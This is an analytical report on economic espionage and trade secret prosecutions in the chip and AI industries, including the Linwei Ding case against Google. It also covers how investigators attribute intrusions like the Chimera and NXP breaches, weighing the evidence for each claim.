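At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors said Ding had stolen the documents to get rich and to help organizations controlled by the Chinese government meet their AI goals. According to the Department of Justice, they presented evidence that he intended to help two such organizations with an AI supercomputer and work with them on custom chips. Their expert witnesses testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years.

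The defence mainly argued that the documents were not legally trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. Ding's lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents. Some documents had no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made some of the information public. The lawyers also argued that Google's labelling was so muddled that nobody seemed to know what the system was.

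These were reasonable points, but wide access inside a company doesn't make information public. Google's employees could open the documents because they worked there, and the company limited what they could do with them. The patent argument is stronger where it applies, because information is no longer secret once its owner has published it. But the argument would have to succeed for each document, and jurors were asked on the verdict form to mark which documents they considered trade secrets.

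Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, also told the jury that Ding had done nothing with the files: "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them." Prosecutors had no evidence that Ding forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or even that he opened the notes after uploading them. That lack of evidence doesn't answer a charge of theft, which is complete when someone takes a secret with the required intent, but it matters a good deal in judging whether China gained anything.

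The jury deliberated for about three hours and found Ding guilty on all 14 counts. The verdict means that all twelve jurors, who had heard the witnesses, found every element of each offence proved beyond reasonable doubt. On the espionage counts, one element was that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state.

The jurors did not hear about Ding's interview with FBI agents, in which he said he took notes from confidential documents "only for my career". Chhabria excluded it because the agents had not read Ding his rights, but readers can still consider it. The interview is evidence that he copied confidential material, since he had little reason to admit that falsely. It is weaker evidence of his motive, because he would probably have denied a worse one even if he had it.

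### Why the judge overturned the espionage verdict

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to acquit him or order a new trial. He rejected an argument that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, and on 29 June he upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. Chhabria left the espionage counts for a later ruling.

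The timing of the evidence was a problem for those counts. Prosecutors presented uploads made between May 2022 and April 2023 as the theft, but the best evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023. Someone who takes files to get rich has not committed economic espionage by taking them, even if months later he thinks of selling his services to a government.

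Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* describes a June hearing at which prosecutors argued that a reasonable jury could infer that Ding had planned to work with the Chinese state as early as May 2022. Judge Chhabria found it "very hard" to infer Ding's intent in April from what he did in September or October.

The prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his personal computer. He was clearly courting state bodies by then, and the prosecutors argued that the download was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria thought the theft was already complete in April, and said that prosecutors had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer agreed that they could have fixed this at trial "with a few sentences". If that is right, the espionage counts failed partly because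 of how the government presented its case.

Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts on 20 August. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in it. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Atkins (2026), in a legal news report, quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Two lawyers, Adams and Brown, concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can help undermine proof of intent. If Ding was improvising, he is less likely to have had a plan involving the Chinese state a year before he approached it.

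Chhabria's distinction between benefiting a government and making money from it seems weaker than his point about timing. A government that buys a working supercomputer also benefits from it, and in 2025 he had accepted that planning to serve public bodies was enough to let the charges go to trial. The timing problem would remain even if he was wrong about the distinction.

An acquittal of this kind means that no rational jury could have found the missing element proved beyond reasonable doubt, even if it read the evidence in the prosecution's favour. This is a stronger criticism of the evidence than a jury's refusal to convict would have been, but it doesn't show that Ding had no wish to help the Chinese government. A reader who only wants to know what is probable might still think it fairly likely that he expected state customers from early on. For that reader, the more important finding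 is that the trial produced no sign of government involvement among his colleagues.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha, while the defence wanted three months of home confinement. Mint reports that the judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". That seems to conflict with "disorganized and feeble", though a person can copy files systematically and still have a poor plan for using them.

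Reports disagree about how much Ding must pay. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports nearly $190,000 in restitution to Google and a $2,500 fine. Mint and Business Today put the fine at $25,000. Mint drew on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, and Business Today may have too, so their agreement is weak evidence for that figure. Soha differs from Miller on the restitution but also gives the fine as $2,500, so $25,000 is probably a mistake.

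Both sides had appealed by October. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On the espionage counts, the appeal judges will decide whether a rational jury could have convicted, without having to defer to Chhabria. If they disagree with him, they can restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

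### What the sanctions add

On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The January 2023 law targets foreign companies and individuals that take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may no longer invest in the five or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

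Officials can impose such sanctions without a trial or proof beyond reasonable doubt. The law also reaches further than the criminal charges. King & Spalding's *US sanctions foreign companies and executive for brokering trade secrets*, a law firm's note on the first use of the act, explains that the act may cover foreign companies that benefit from a theft without taking part in it. Sanctions therefore show that the US government believes a company met the act's test. These sanctions do not restore the espionage finding, because the State Department accused companies of benefiting from the theft, not the Chinese government of ordering it.

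The accusation against MiraclePlus depends on whether it invested in Zhisuan, which bank records would settle. The State Department says that the firm gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that MiraclePlus denied investing. The Wire China had earlier reported that Ding signed an agreement on 20 November 2023 giving MiraclePlus 7 percent of the company. The denial and the earlier report could both be accurate if MiraclePlus signed but never paid. Even a completed investment would not show that MiraclePlus knew about the theft, since prosecutors said that Ding had deceived the firm to gain admission.

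China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, but gave no details about Ding that anyone could check.

### How the five claims fared

The court record firmly establishes that someone took something, which is one of the five claims a report of state theft usually makes. Google's logs show the uploads, the defence agreed that Ding had copied notes, and the judge upheld the theft convictions on review.

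The record shows that the material had some value, but not how much. The law requires only that a secret have some value because others don't know it. The government's experts thought the documents would save a competitor much of the design work, while the defence's expert, Steve Novak, thought it "very implausible" that anyone could use them to replicate the system or parts of it. The two sides' experts may have been answering different questions, since documents can shorten a project without being enough to complete it. The restitution doesn't measure the documents' value to a competitor, because it compensates Google for its losses and Google still has its designs.

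On the state's role, prosecutors tried to prove only that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit, and the judge found that they had not proved even that. Nothing reported from the trial suggests that the state directed or paid for the theft.

Neither offence required prosecutors to prove that the secrets reached someone who could use them, so this was barely tested. The partial exception is a demonstration video that Ding uploaded for MiraclePlus in August 2023. Google's logs show that a MiraclePlus executive watched it, and prosecutors said that Ding presented Google's technology in it as his own. But a video made to impress investors discloses far less than a set of designs. Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build a product, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), and Zhisuan is now defunct.

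The case is directly relevant to frontier AI developers because Google is one. Ding, a mid-level engineer there, copied confidential documents for about a year before anyone stopped him. This is good evidence about how well Google protected documents in 2022 and 2023, but much weaker evidence about what foreign governments attempt, since Ding seems to have acted for himself.

### An espionage conviction after the acquittal

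Before a ruling in August, writers could accurately call Ding's case the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI, if nobody had overlooked an earlier one. That conviction no longer stands, but some sources still report it. Nitrosworld Wiki's *United States v. Linwei Ding*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article made before the ruling, calls the case the first of its kind in US history and says Ding was found guilty on all 14 counts and awaits sentencing. The Justice Department's January announcement, last updated on the day of the verdict, has the espionage conviction in its title.

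Some news reports repeated the old version after the sanctions. On 20 October, two months after the acquittal, China Money Network described Ding as an engineer convicted of economic espionage. A day later Kikar HaShabbat, in the headline of its Israeli news report *ארה"ב זועמת*, promised to reveal who had "sent" him, although the article mentioned that the judge had thrown out the espionage charges. The Associated Press also reported the judge's decision, so the information was easy to find.

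Readers who see the claim can check whether its source was published before 20 August 2026 or relies on one that was. If the government wins its appeal, the claim will become accurate again.

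## Other prosecutions over chip technology

Linwei Ding's trial produced no sign that the Chinese government had sent him to take Google's secrets. Prosecutors have occasionally found evidence of state direction in other cases, most clearly in one about aircraft engines rather than chips. In November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted Yanjun Xu of conspiring and attempting to commit economic espionage and steal trade secrets. Xu was an officer of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), which runs China's foreign intelligence operations.

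### What proof of state direction looks like

According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024), Xu joined the MSS in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in Jiangsu province, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. He and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies to give paid lectures in China. Xu often posed as Qu Hui, a director of a provincial science association.

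Before a visit, specialists linked to state-owned aviation companies or a university in Nanjing told Xu which technology they wanted. They met the visitor during the trip, and afterwards they judged the value of the information and decided what to ask for next. The evidence therefore covered who wanted the material, who collected it and who would use it.

In 2017 one of Xu's contacts used LinkedIn to invite David Zheng, who worked on composite fan blades at GE Aviation, to give a talk in Nanjing. The FBI began investigating the trip, and that November Zheng agreed to cooperate. Xu asked him for a directory of the files on his work computer, then told him to copy GE files to a portable drive and bring the computer to Europe. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018. He was carrying $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive, and his photographs included one of a handwritten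 list of questions about the fan blades.

At trial Xu claimed that he wanted only public information. The appeal judges replied that he would not then have needed an alias, a cover story or a meeting place out of sight of Zheng's colleagues. An intelligence officer might take those precautions out of habit, even with harmless contacts. Xu's request for a list of every file on Zheng's work computer is stronger evidence against his claim, because nobody looking for public information would need that list.

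The operation against GE failed because the FBI controlled Zheng's side of it and GE helped choose what he sent. Xu had got further elsewhere, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. In 2013 he directed a recruit at a French engine maker's plant in China to plant malware on a colleague's computer to get into the company's network in France. He also worked with other MSS officers to hack or copy visitors' computers in their hotel rooms while the visitors were at dinner.

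The appeal court upheld Xu's conviction and 20-year sentence in August 2024. The Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal* reports that President Biden granted him clemency that November to secure the release of Americans held in China. The clemency did not overturn the courts' findings.

Prosecutors had such good evidence partly because Xu left China with his phones. Police took four phones from him and a colleague, and someone remotely wiped one of them soon afterwards. Officials who give a thief orders can usually stay at home, where American investigators can't search them. The lack of messages from officials in a chip case is therefore only weak evidence that none were involved, though it is no reason to assume that any were.

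### A state university and a business in phone filters

Of the chip technology cases, Hao Zhang's probably has the best evidence of help from a state body. Zhang had worked for Skyworks, an American chip company, and his associate Wei Pang for its competitor Avago. The secrets concerned filters that protect a phone's radio signal from interference, so they have little direct connection with AI. In June 2020, after a four-day trial without a jury, Judge Edward Davila found Zhang guilty of economic espionage and trade secret theft.

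According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Citizen Convicted Of Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, and Conspiracy*, Zhang and others started a competing business in China in 2006, and he and Pang shared secrets while they still worked for the American companies. They then connected the business to Tianjin University, a state institution. University officials planned a new company in the Cayman Islands, and by 2009 the two men had left their American jobs to follow that plan. Zhang also obtained patents in his own name using information he knew came from Avago.

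The Justice Department reported after the sentencing that Davila found Zhang had intended to start a business in China with the stolen information and had known that it would benefit state bodies, including the university. Ding's espionage convictions failed on this point because he approached state bodies only after the uploads. Zhang, however, already had the university as a partner by 2010, when the period covered by his conviction began.

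The officials' plan is evidence of active support from a public institution. But university administrators who want a profitable laboratory are very different from an intelligence service with a list of requirements, and the department described no orders from Beijing. Mealey's *Professor Sentenced To 18 Months' Imprisonment For Stealing Trade Secrets* (2020) reports that Davila also ordered Zhang to pay $476,834.81 in restitution. The prison term should have ended by 2022.

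### Micron's memory secrets

Micron, an American company, makes dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the type of chip that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. In January 2016 United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry that did not make DRAM, agreed to develop it with Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. Jinhua would contribute up to $300 million, share ownership of the results and mass-produce the chips.

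UMC pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in October 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. The Justice Department's *Taiwan Company Pleads Guilty to Trade Secret Theft in Criminal Case* summarises the facts UMC admitted. UMC had hired three people from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary. One of them, Stephen Chen, led the negotiations with Jinhua and recruited the other two, J.T. Ho and Kenny Wang, who brought Micron's confidential files with them.

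UMC's IT staff found Micron material on Ho's work computer. Chen then approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that employees could open the files without the IT staff noticing. Wang used one file to adjust UMC's design rules, which set limits such as the minimum spacing between features on a chip. When Taiwanese investigators searched the offices, Ho and Wang asked a colleague to hide papers, USB drives and a laptop. Chen became president of Jinhua the same month.

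These admissions are strong evidence of theft, because a company would be unlikely to invent details like the hidden laptop, and those details match what Taiwanese investigators found. UMC did have a reason to settle, since prosecutors had sought penalties of up to $9 billion and dropped the other charges in return for the plea. The admissions did not bind Jinhua, which went to trial.

Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges* reports that she concluded prosecutors had failed to prove that Jinhua misappropriated Micron's data, even with UMC's help. It is hard to tell which part of their case she found weakest. She ruled orally, and the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024) reports that the one-page written order contains no substantive reasons. Micron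 had already settled its own lawsuit against Jinhua.

The most suggestive evidence of a state role is that Jinhua, a state-owned company, financed the project in which Wang used the stolen file and would have received the results. But Jinhua was paying a contractor to develop a memory chip, which implicates it in the theft only if it knew what the contractor was doing. Chen's new job might mean that Jinhua knew, or only that it wanted the man who had run the project.

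A court in Taichung, Taiwan, had gone further in June 2020. *UMC and its high-ranking employees were found guilty* (2020), a summary of the verdict, reports that the court found Jinhua had paid part of Ho's salary and that the defendants knew the results would go to mainland China for production. The court sentenced Ho, Wang and their manager, surnamed Rong, to between four and a half and six and a half years.

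In January 2022 an appeal court replaced that verdict, acquitting Rong and reducing the sentences to a year for Ho and six months for Wang, both on probation. It also cut UMC's fine from NT$100 million to NT$20 million, according to TIPLO's *UMC handed TWD20 million for trade secrets theft lawsuit launched by Micron* (2022). Ho and Wang had pleaded guilty and UMC had settled with Micron, so the lighter sentences don't mean that the evidence of theft had been discredited.

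### National security laws and ordinary competitors

South Korea and Taiwan have laws to protect technology that they consider vital to the country. The recipient of the technology may be an ordinary company from a friendly country, so a conviction under one of these laws does not by itself show state espionage.

In Taiwan, Chen Li-ming left an engineering job at TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's local subsidiary. Tokyo Electron is a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with chip-making equipment. Focus Taiwan (2026) reports that Chen repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025. Some of it concerned etching equipment for TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process. Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron sell more equipment to TSMC.

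On 27 April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the court also sentenced three former TSMC employees, Chen Wei-chieh to six years, Wu Ping-chun to three and Ko Yi-ping to two, and gave Lu Yi-yin of Tokyo Electron's subsidiary a suspended sentence of ten months. The newspaper also reports that the court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million ($4.77 million) but suspended the fine for three years. The case was the first against a company under Taiwan's National Security Act. The ruling was open to appeal.

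AFP's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026) reports that the court found Chen's motive was his own performance at work. His sentence is more than six times as long as Zhang's for economic espionage. Readers therefore can't judge whether a state was involved from the length of a prison sentence or from the words "national security" in a law's name.

In South Korea, the main cases concern Samsung's DRAM process and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a Chinese chip maker. On 22 April 2026 a Seoul court sentenced a 56-year-old former Samsung researcher, whom it identified only as Jeon, to seven years in prison. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung engineer sentenced to 7 years in prison* reports that Jeon leaked more than 600 manufacturing steps and received about $2 million in return. According to PC Gamer, the court said he had harmed the country as well as Samsung.

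A former Samsung manager named Kim received seven years in prison and a fine of 200 million won in February 2025. An appeal court cut his prison term to six years that July because he had cooperated with investigators, Financial News' *'Semiconductor Technology Leak to China' Former Samsung Electronics Manager Sentenced* (2025) reports. His conviction and Jeon's should probably be counted as parts of one operation, because Lee (2026), in *Former Researcher Sentenced to Seven Years in Prison*, says that Jeon acted together with a former Samsung executive called Kim. Reports call Kim's material 18-nanometre technology and Jeon's 10-nanometre, but memory makers describe everything from 10 to 19 nanometres as "10-nanometre class", so both labels could describe the same technology.

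A former SK Hynix employee who wanted a job at a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei took technical data from SK Hynix. An appeal court upheld his 18-month sentence, according to *Former SK Hanik Employee Who Stole Trade Secrets* (Baek, 2026). In both Korean cases, the reported findings are about employees and the companies they left for, and don't include orders from the Chinese government.

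### The charges over processor secrets and Iran

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted three Silicon Valley engineers, Samaneh Ghandali, Mohammadjavad Khosravi and Soroor Ghandali. According to the Justice Department's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, prosecutors accuse them of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies, conspiring to do so, and obstructing justice. San Jose Inside reports that the engineers allegedly moved documents about processor security and cryptography to personal accounts, to devices from one another's workplaces and to Iran.

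Prosecutors did not charge the defendants with economic espionage, so they would not need to prove that the defendants meant to help the Iranian government. Even if the files went to Iran, that alone would not show who wanted them there.

### Whether stolen know-how sped up production

Evidence that someone stole a manufacturing process is much more common than evidence that a factory started work sooner as a result. The closest finding came from the Taichung court, which held that Wang gave Micron's process data to UMC's engineers and that this saved UMC considerable development time and cost. The appeal court vacated that verdict, but it also found that Ho and Wang had used Micron's secrets.

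UMC's lawyers disputed the finding. Todd (2020), in *The Latham Team That Whittled DOJ’s ‘China Initiative’ Case Against UMC Down*, quotes one of them, Catherine Palmer, as saying that the Taichung court saw no evidence that UMC used the leaked secret or gave it to the Chinese company. Palmer was defending her client, which had just admitted in California that Wang used a Micron file to adjust UMC's design rules. Both statements could be true if she meant that the secret never reached a finished product. The admission shows that the file was useful to UMC, but not how many months it saved.

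According to Reuters, South Korean authorities also believe the Samsung leak to CXMT helped pave the way for China's development of high-bandwidth memory. This is plausible, because a company needs good DRAM before it can stack it into high-bandwidth memory, and knowing 600 steps of a working process would spare engineers many failed experiments. But CXMT also had its own engineers and could lawfully hire experienced people, so its progress doesn't show how much the leak contributed. Better evidence would be CXMT production records containing Samsung's settings, with test results from before and after CXMT received them.

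In Zhang's case, prosecutors alleged in 2015 that the secrets had let Tianjin University build and equip a filter factory and win commercial and military contracts, according to the Justice Department. If true, this is the most concrete benefit in any of these cases. The announcement of the verdict five years later was more modest, mentioning Zhang's patents and his use of the secrets in a university laboratory.

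Courts have no standard way to value a stolen process. In Xu's case, the probation office started from the cost of developing an engine, which GE put at $107 million. The trial judge instead estimated the profit that GE would have lost if China had built a competing engine. He assumed that the competitor would take 1 percent of GE's business for one year:

0.01 × $5,009.4 million = $50.094 million

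The appeal court approved this as a conservative estimate. It is conservative, but it depends almost entirely on assumptions about a product that nobody had built. If the competitor had taken 5 percent for ten years, the same method would have given about $2.5 billion.

The Micron figures vary even more. In a 2019 speech to the United Nations, President Trump valued the designs that Jinhua had allegedly stolen at up to $8.7 billion. UMC's fine was less than 1 percent of that. Neither number measures what the recipient gained, since the fine was set in a plea bargain and the larger figure predated any trial. The $2 million that Jeon reportedly received from CXMT may be a better guide, because a buyer spending its own money has a reason not to overpay. It is probably a lower limit, since CXMT is unlikely to have paid Jeon everything it expected to gain.

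### Prosecutions that failed

American prosecutors have had particular trouble convicting Chinese state-owned companies. Besides Jinhua, they charged Pangang Group and three subsidiaries in 2012 over technology for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment. Prosecutors alleged that Chinese officials had enlisted a California engineer, Walter Liew, to obtain the technology from the American company DuPont, and that Pangang had agreed to pay him about $28 million. A jury convicted Liew in 2014. Pangang's trial began on 7 July 2026, and the Justice Department permanently dropped the case six days later. The department gave no explanation, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley.

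These failed prosecutions are weaker evidence of innocence than similar failures against American companies would be, because much of the relevant evidence is in China and some of it is decades old. But for the same reasons, no court has confirmed the accusations. Citing the Jinhua or Pangang indictment as an established case of state theft means relying on claims that prosecutors did not prove despite having years to do so.

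The Jinhua indictment was also the showpiece of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that Attorney General Jeff Sessions announced in November 2018 to prioritise Chinese trade secret cases. Prosecutors soon also used the programme to charge university scientists with hiding their links to Chinese institutions from the American agencies that funded their research.

Anming Hu, a professor whom prosecutors accused of hiding such links from NASA, went to trial in June 2021. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict. That September the judge acquitted him of every charge, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the judge found no reasonable reading of the evidence showing that Hu knowingly broke the disclosure rules. Hu's case was not about stolen technology, so the number of China Initiative prosecutions can't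 be used as a count of thefts.

Critics said that the China Initiative punished paperwork errors and led investigators to suspect scientists because of their Chinese ancestry. The Justice Department replied to the first complaint that concealment was part of a systematic effort by the Chinese government to exploit American research, even where nobody stole anything. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended the initiative in February 2022 and moved its work into a broader programme that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. He said that genuine security concerns had driven the cases but accepted that grouping them under that name had fostered a harmful perception of bias.

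Connections to China are not enough to justify suspecting someone of spying, even though Xu generally targeted people who had them. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 engineers, 2,000 of them with family ties to China. Five of the 10,000 secretly work for Chinese intelligence, and four of those five have such ties. Spying is then much more common among engineers with ties to China than among their colleagues, but 1,996 of the 2,000 are innocent. An investigator needs evidence of what a person did, such as the file requests and cash in Xu's case.

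### The cases against the five claims

The last column is a judgement about how far each case bears on theft from frontier AI developers.

| Case | Was something taken? | Was it valuable? | What was the state's role? | Did it reach someone who could use it? | Relevance to frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and GE Aviation | The attempt on the fan blades failed | Yes, though the $50 million figure rests on assumptions | Proved: an intelligence officer ran the operation | No, but specialists tied to state-owned companies were ready to use it | High for method: an intelligence service could approach AI engineers the same way |
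| Zhang and the phone filters | Proved | Yes: Avago spent over 20 years on it | The judge found that he knew state bodies would benefit; university officials supported the business | Yes: Zhang used it himself | Moderate: insiders took secrets to a new company |
| UMC, Jinhua and Micron | UMC admitted it | Yes, but by how much is disputed | Not proved: the court acquitted the state-owned company | UMC used it; prosecutors failed to prove their case against Jinhua | Moderate: new employees brought a competitor's files |
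| Samsung and CXMT | Proved in court | Probably very: over 600 process steps | The reported findings include none | Yes, according to the authorities | Moderate: a competitor paid for know-how |
| SK Hynix and Huawei's subsidiary | Proved in court | Some value; amount unclear | The reported findings include none | Not clear from the reported findings | Moderate: an employee took data to get a new job |
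| TSMC and Tokyo Electron | Proved, subject to appeal | Yes: it concerned an advanced process | None found: the motive was job performance | Yes: it helped a supplier improve its bids | High for training methods, which people can photograph or describe; low for model weights, which are far too large |
| Processor secrets and Iran | Alleged | Alleged | Not part of the listed charges | Files allegedly went to Iran; no proven recipient | High if proved, because Google is one of the alleged victims |

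## Judging reports of intrusions into chip companies, and counts of attacks

When an employee steals files, the company can usually tell the police who did it. After a hack, investigators have only the traces left on computers to work out who broke in and whether a government was involved. Most public accusations about break-ins at chip companies come from security companies that have studied such traces, and courts have rarely tested these accusations.

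### How investigators identify intruders

Investigators often start with the intruders' tools. If two victims find the same unusual malicious program on their computers, one group may have attacked both. But many intruders use programs that anyone can get, such as Cobalt Strike, which companies buy to test their own defences and criminals copy. Chinese groups also share private tools. The security company Recorded Future (2024) judged that the Chinese hacking contractor i-SOON "very likely" uses and sells access to two custom programs, Winnti and ShadowPad. Finding Winnti on a victim's computer therefore suggests that the hackers were Chinese, but doesn't identify the group. Even if investigators identify a contractor, they may still not know who hired it.

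Infrastructure means the servers and web addresses through which intruders control their programs. An address used in two break-ins connects them, but intruders can rent servers from Google or Microsoft like anyone else, or use computers they have already hacked. They may also disguise a server. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated spying on government networks and found what looked like a honeypot on the intruders' servers. A honeypot is a decoy that researchers normally set up to attract hackers, so anyone who found these servers might have dismissed them as harmless.

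The times when intruders type commands can reveal their working day, and so their time zone. But many countries share a time zone, and intruders may work the victim's office hours so that their logins look normal. Language settings and comments in the code are also useful clues, but they are easy to plant.

The choice of targets suggests who would want the material. Chip designs fit a government's industrial plans, but they would be just as useful to a private competitor or a thief who hopes to sell them.

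Operators also make mistakes, such as renting a server with a personal email address, that can identify a person, which tools and time zones can't. Intruders can also stage such mistakes. In 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and its makers had copied part of a file from North Korean malware to mislead investigators. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers. This kind of deception, called a false flag, is harder to keep up over a long campaign, because the intruders have to get every clue right for months.

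Intelligence agencies may have better evidence, such as intercepted messages or an informant's account. It can show who gave the orders, which evidence from the victim's computers almost never does. But agencies seldom publish it, so readers usually have to trust the agency's judgement and motives.

Several clues that agree are weaker evidence than they seem if they all bear on the same question. Chinese text, activity during Chinese working hours and a Chinese tool all make it more likely that the hackers were Chinese, but they don't help much in determining whether the hackers worked for the state, for a company or for themselves.

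### Chimera in Taiwan's chip industry

In 2020 the Taiwanese security company CyCraft gave the name Chimera to a group it had found in the networks of chip companies at Hsinchu Science Park. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* covers two of the victims in detail without naming them.

At the first company, CyCraft saw malicious activity on 9 and 10 December 2019. The intruders logged in through the company's remote-access server with an employee's real password, which CyCraft believes they got from a separate data breach. They installed Cobalt Strike under the name of Google's update program and copied the database of employees' scrambled passwords to crack elsewhere. They then planted a master password on the server that checks logins. Employees' own passwords still worked, so nobody would notice the change. The intruders reached 15 computers and six accounts.

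The intruders had been inside the second company for more than a year. They came back about once a quarter to collect new data, according to *Operation Chimera*, slides that CyCraft researchers Chen, Lin and Jiang presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2020.

The intruders packed files into encrypted archives before sending them out. Investigators recovered some of the commands, and CyCraft knew what the intruders had collected mainly from the file names in them. The files named included a project roadmap, chip settings and an installation guide for a software development kit, the tools a chip company gives programmers. CyCraft thought the intruders had probably taken source code as well. The names are good evidence of what the intruders wanted, but not of how much it was worth. A competitor could learn a lot from a roadmap but probably very little from an installation guide.

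CyCraft's numbers changed between the two documents. In the written report, the attack on the second company lasted from 7 October 2018 to 18 November 2019 and affected 24 computers. In the slides, it lasted from 7 August 2018 to 11 December 2019 and affected 14. The number of victims is even less certain. CyCraft investigated "3+" companies, and feedback on its first report suggested that the group had targeted more than seven. In the last slides, CyCraft called those seven "compromised". A company can be targeted without the attackers getting into its network, and a reader who quotes only the conclusion would miss that difference.

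CyCraft's attribution has two parts, and it was much surer of the first. It had "high confidence" that a single group carried out the attacks. The best evidence is that CyCraft found the same program for planting the master password, one it had not seen before, at both companies. The intruders also used the same copy of WinRAR, a common archiving program, with one byte changed. This is weaker evidence than CyCraft suggested, because other hackers had ten years to get the altered file. Chen and colleagues note that someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a shared malware database, in 2009.

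On the group's origin, CyCraft wrote only that "we suspect the attacker is a China-based hacker group". The slides gave more reasons. The intruders used simplified Chinese characters and worked Monday to Friday, from 8:30 to 20:30 in the UTC+8 time zone, with an hour for lunch. CyCraft had also re-examined a program that it first took for a harmless network tool and decided that it was Winnti.

The working hours barely help distinguish a Chinese group from a Taiwanese competitor's hackers (the likelihood ratio is about 1), because Taiwan is in the same time zone as China. The simplified characters help more, since Taiwan uses traditional ones, and the link to Winnti also helps. Together they make a Chinese group fairly likely. They don't show who wanted the files, and CyCraft left that open, suggesting either business competition or a country's industrial strategy. The company has since been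 less careful on its website, where a link to what seems to be the same research calls the group "China-sponsored".

Because CyCraft did not name the victims, there is no public account from any of them to compare with its own.

### The long stay in NXP's network

In January 2021 the British security company NCC Group and its Dutch subsidiary Fox-IT described a similar group, which had gone after chip companies' designs and airlines' passenger data. They had investigated the break-ins between October 2019 and April 2020. According to Security Magazine, they had "moderate confidence" that one group was responsible and that it operated "in Chinese interests". The second phrase means that the theft would help China, but not necessarily that the Chinese government ordered or paid for it.

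CyCraft then compared the two sets of findings and concluded with high confidence that the groups were the same. The main figure in CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* is that 42 of 67 techniques appeared in both campaigns. This overlap is hard to interpret because many of the 42 are routine, such as logging in with a real account or listing the files on a computer. It would mean little if two unrelated groups typically shared 35 of the 67, and CyCraft didn't report how many such groups share. A program for uploading stolen files to cloud storage was better evidence, because it was identical in both campaigns. However, Fox-IT had not seen Winnti at its clients. CyCraft also acknowledged that Chinese groups share tools, methods and possibly staff, which makes "high confidence" seem too strong.

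Neither company named NXP, a Dutch maker of chips for smartcards, phones and cars. The Dutch newspaper NRC did in November 2023, citing several sources familiar with the incident. Slashdot's *Hackers Spent 2+ Years Looting Secrets of Chipmaker NXP Before Being Detected* reproduces much of an Ars Technica article about NRC's findings. The intruders were in NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020. They searched mailboxes and shared drives, and returned every few weeks to look for new data.

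According to Shilov, in *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*, the hackers took login details from earlier leaks at sites such as LinkedIn, guessed passwords, and changed the phone numbers to which NXP sent its security codes. Fox-IT, not NXP, discovered the intrusion. It was investigating a break-in at the airline Transavia when it noticed connections from NXP's internet addresses, according to van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*. If the same group had not also broken into the airline, it might have stayed in NXP's network longer.

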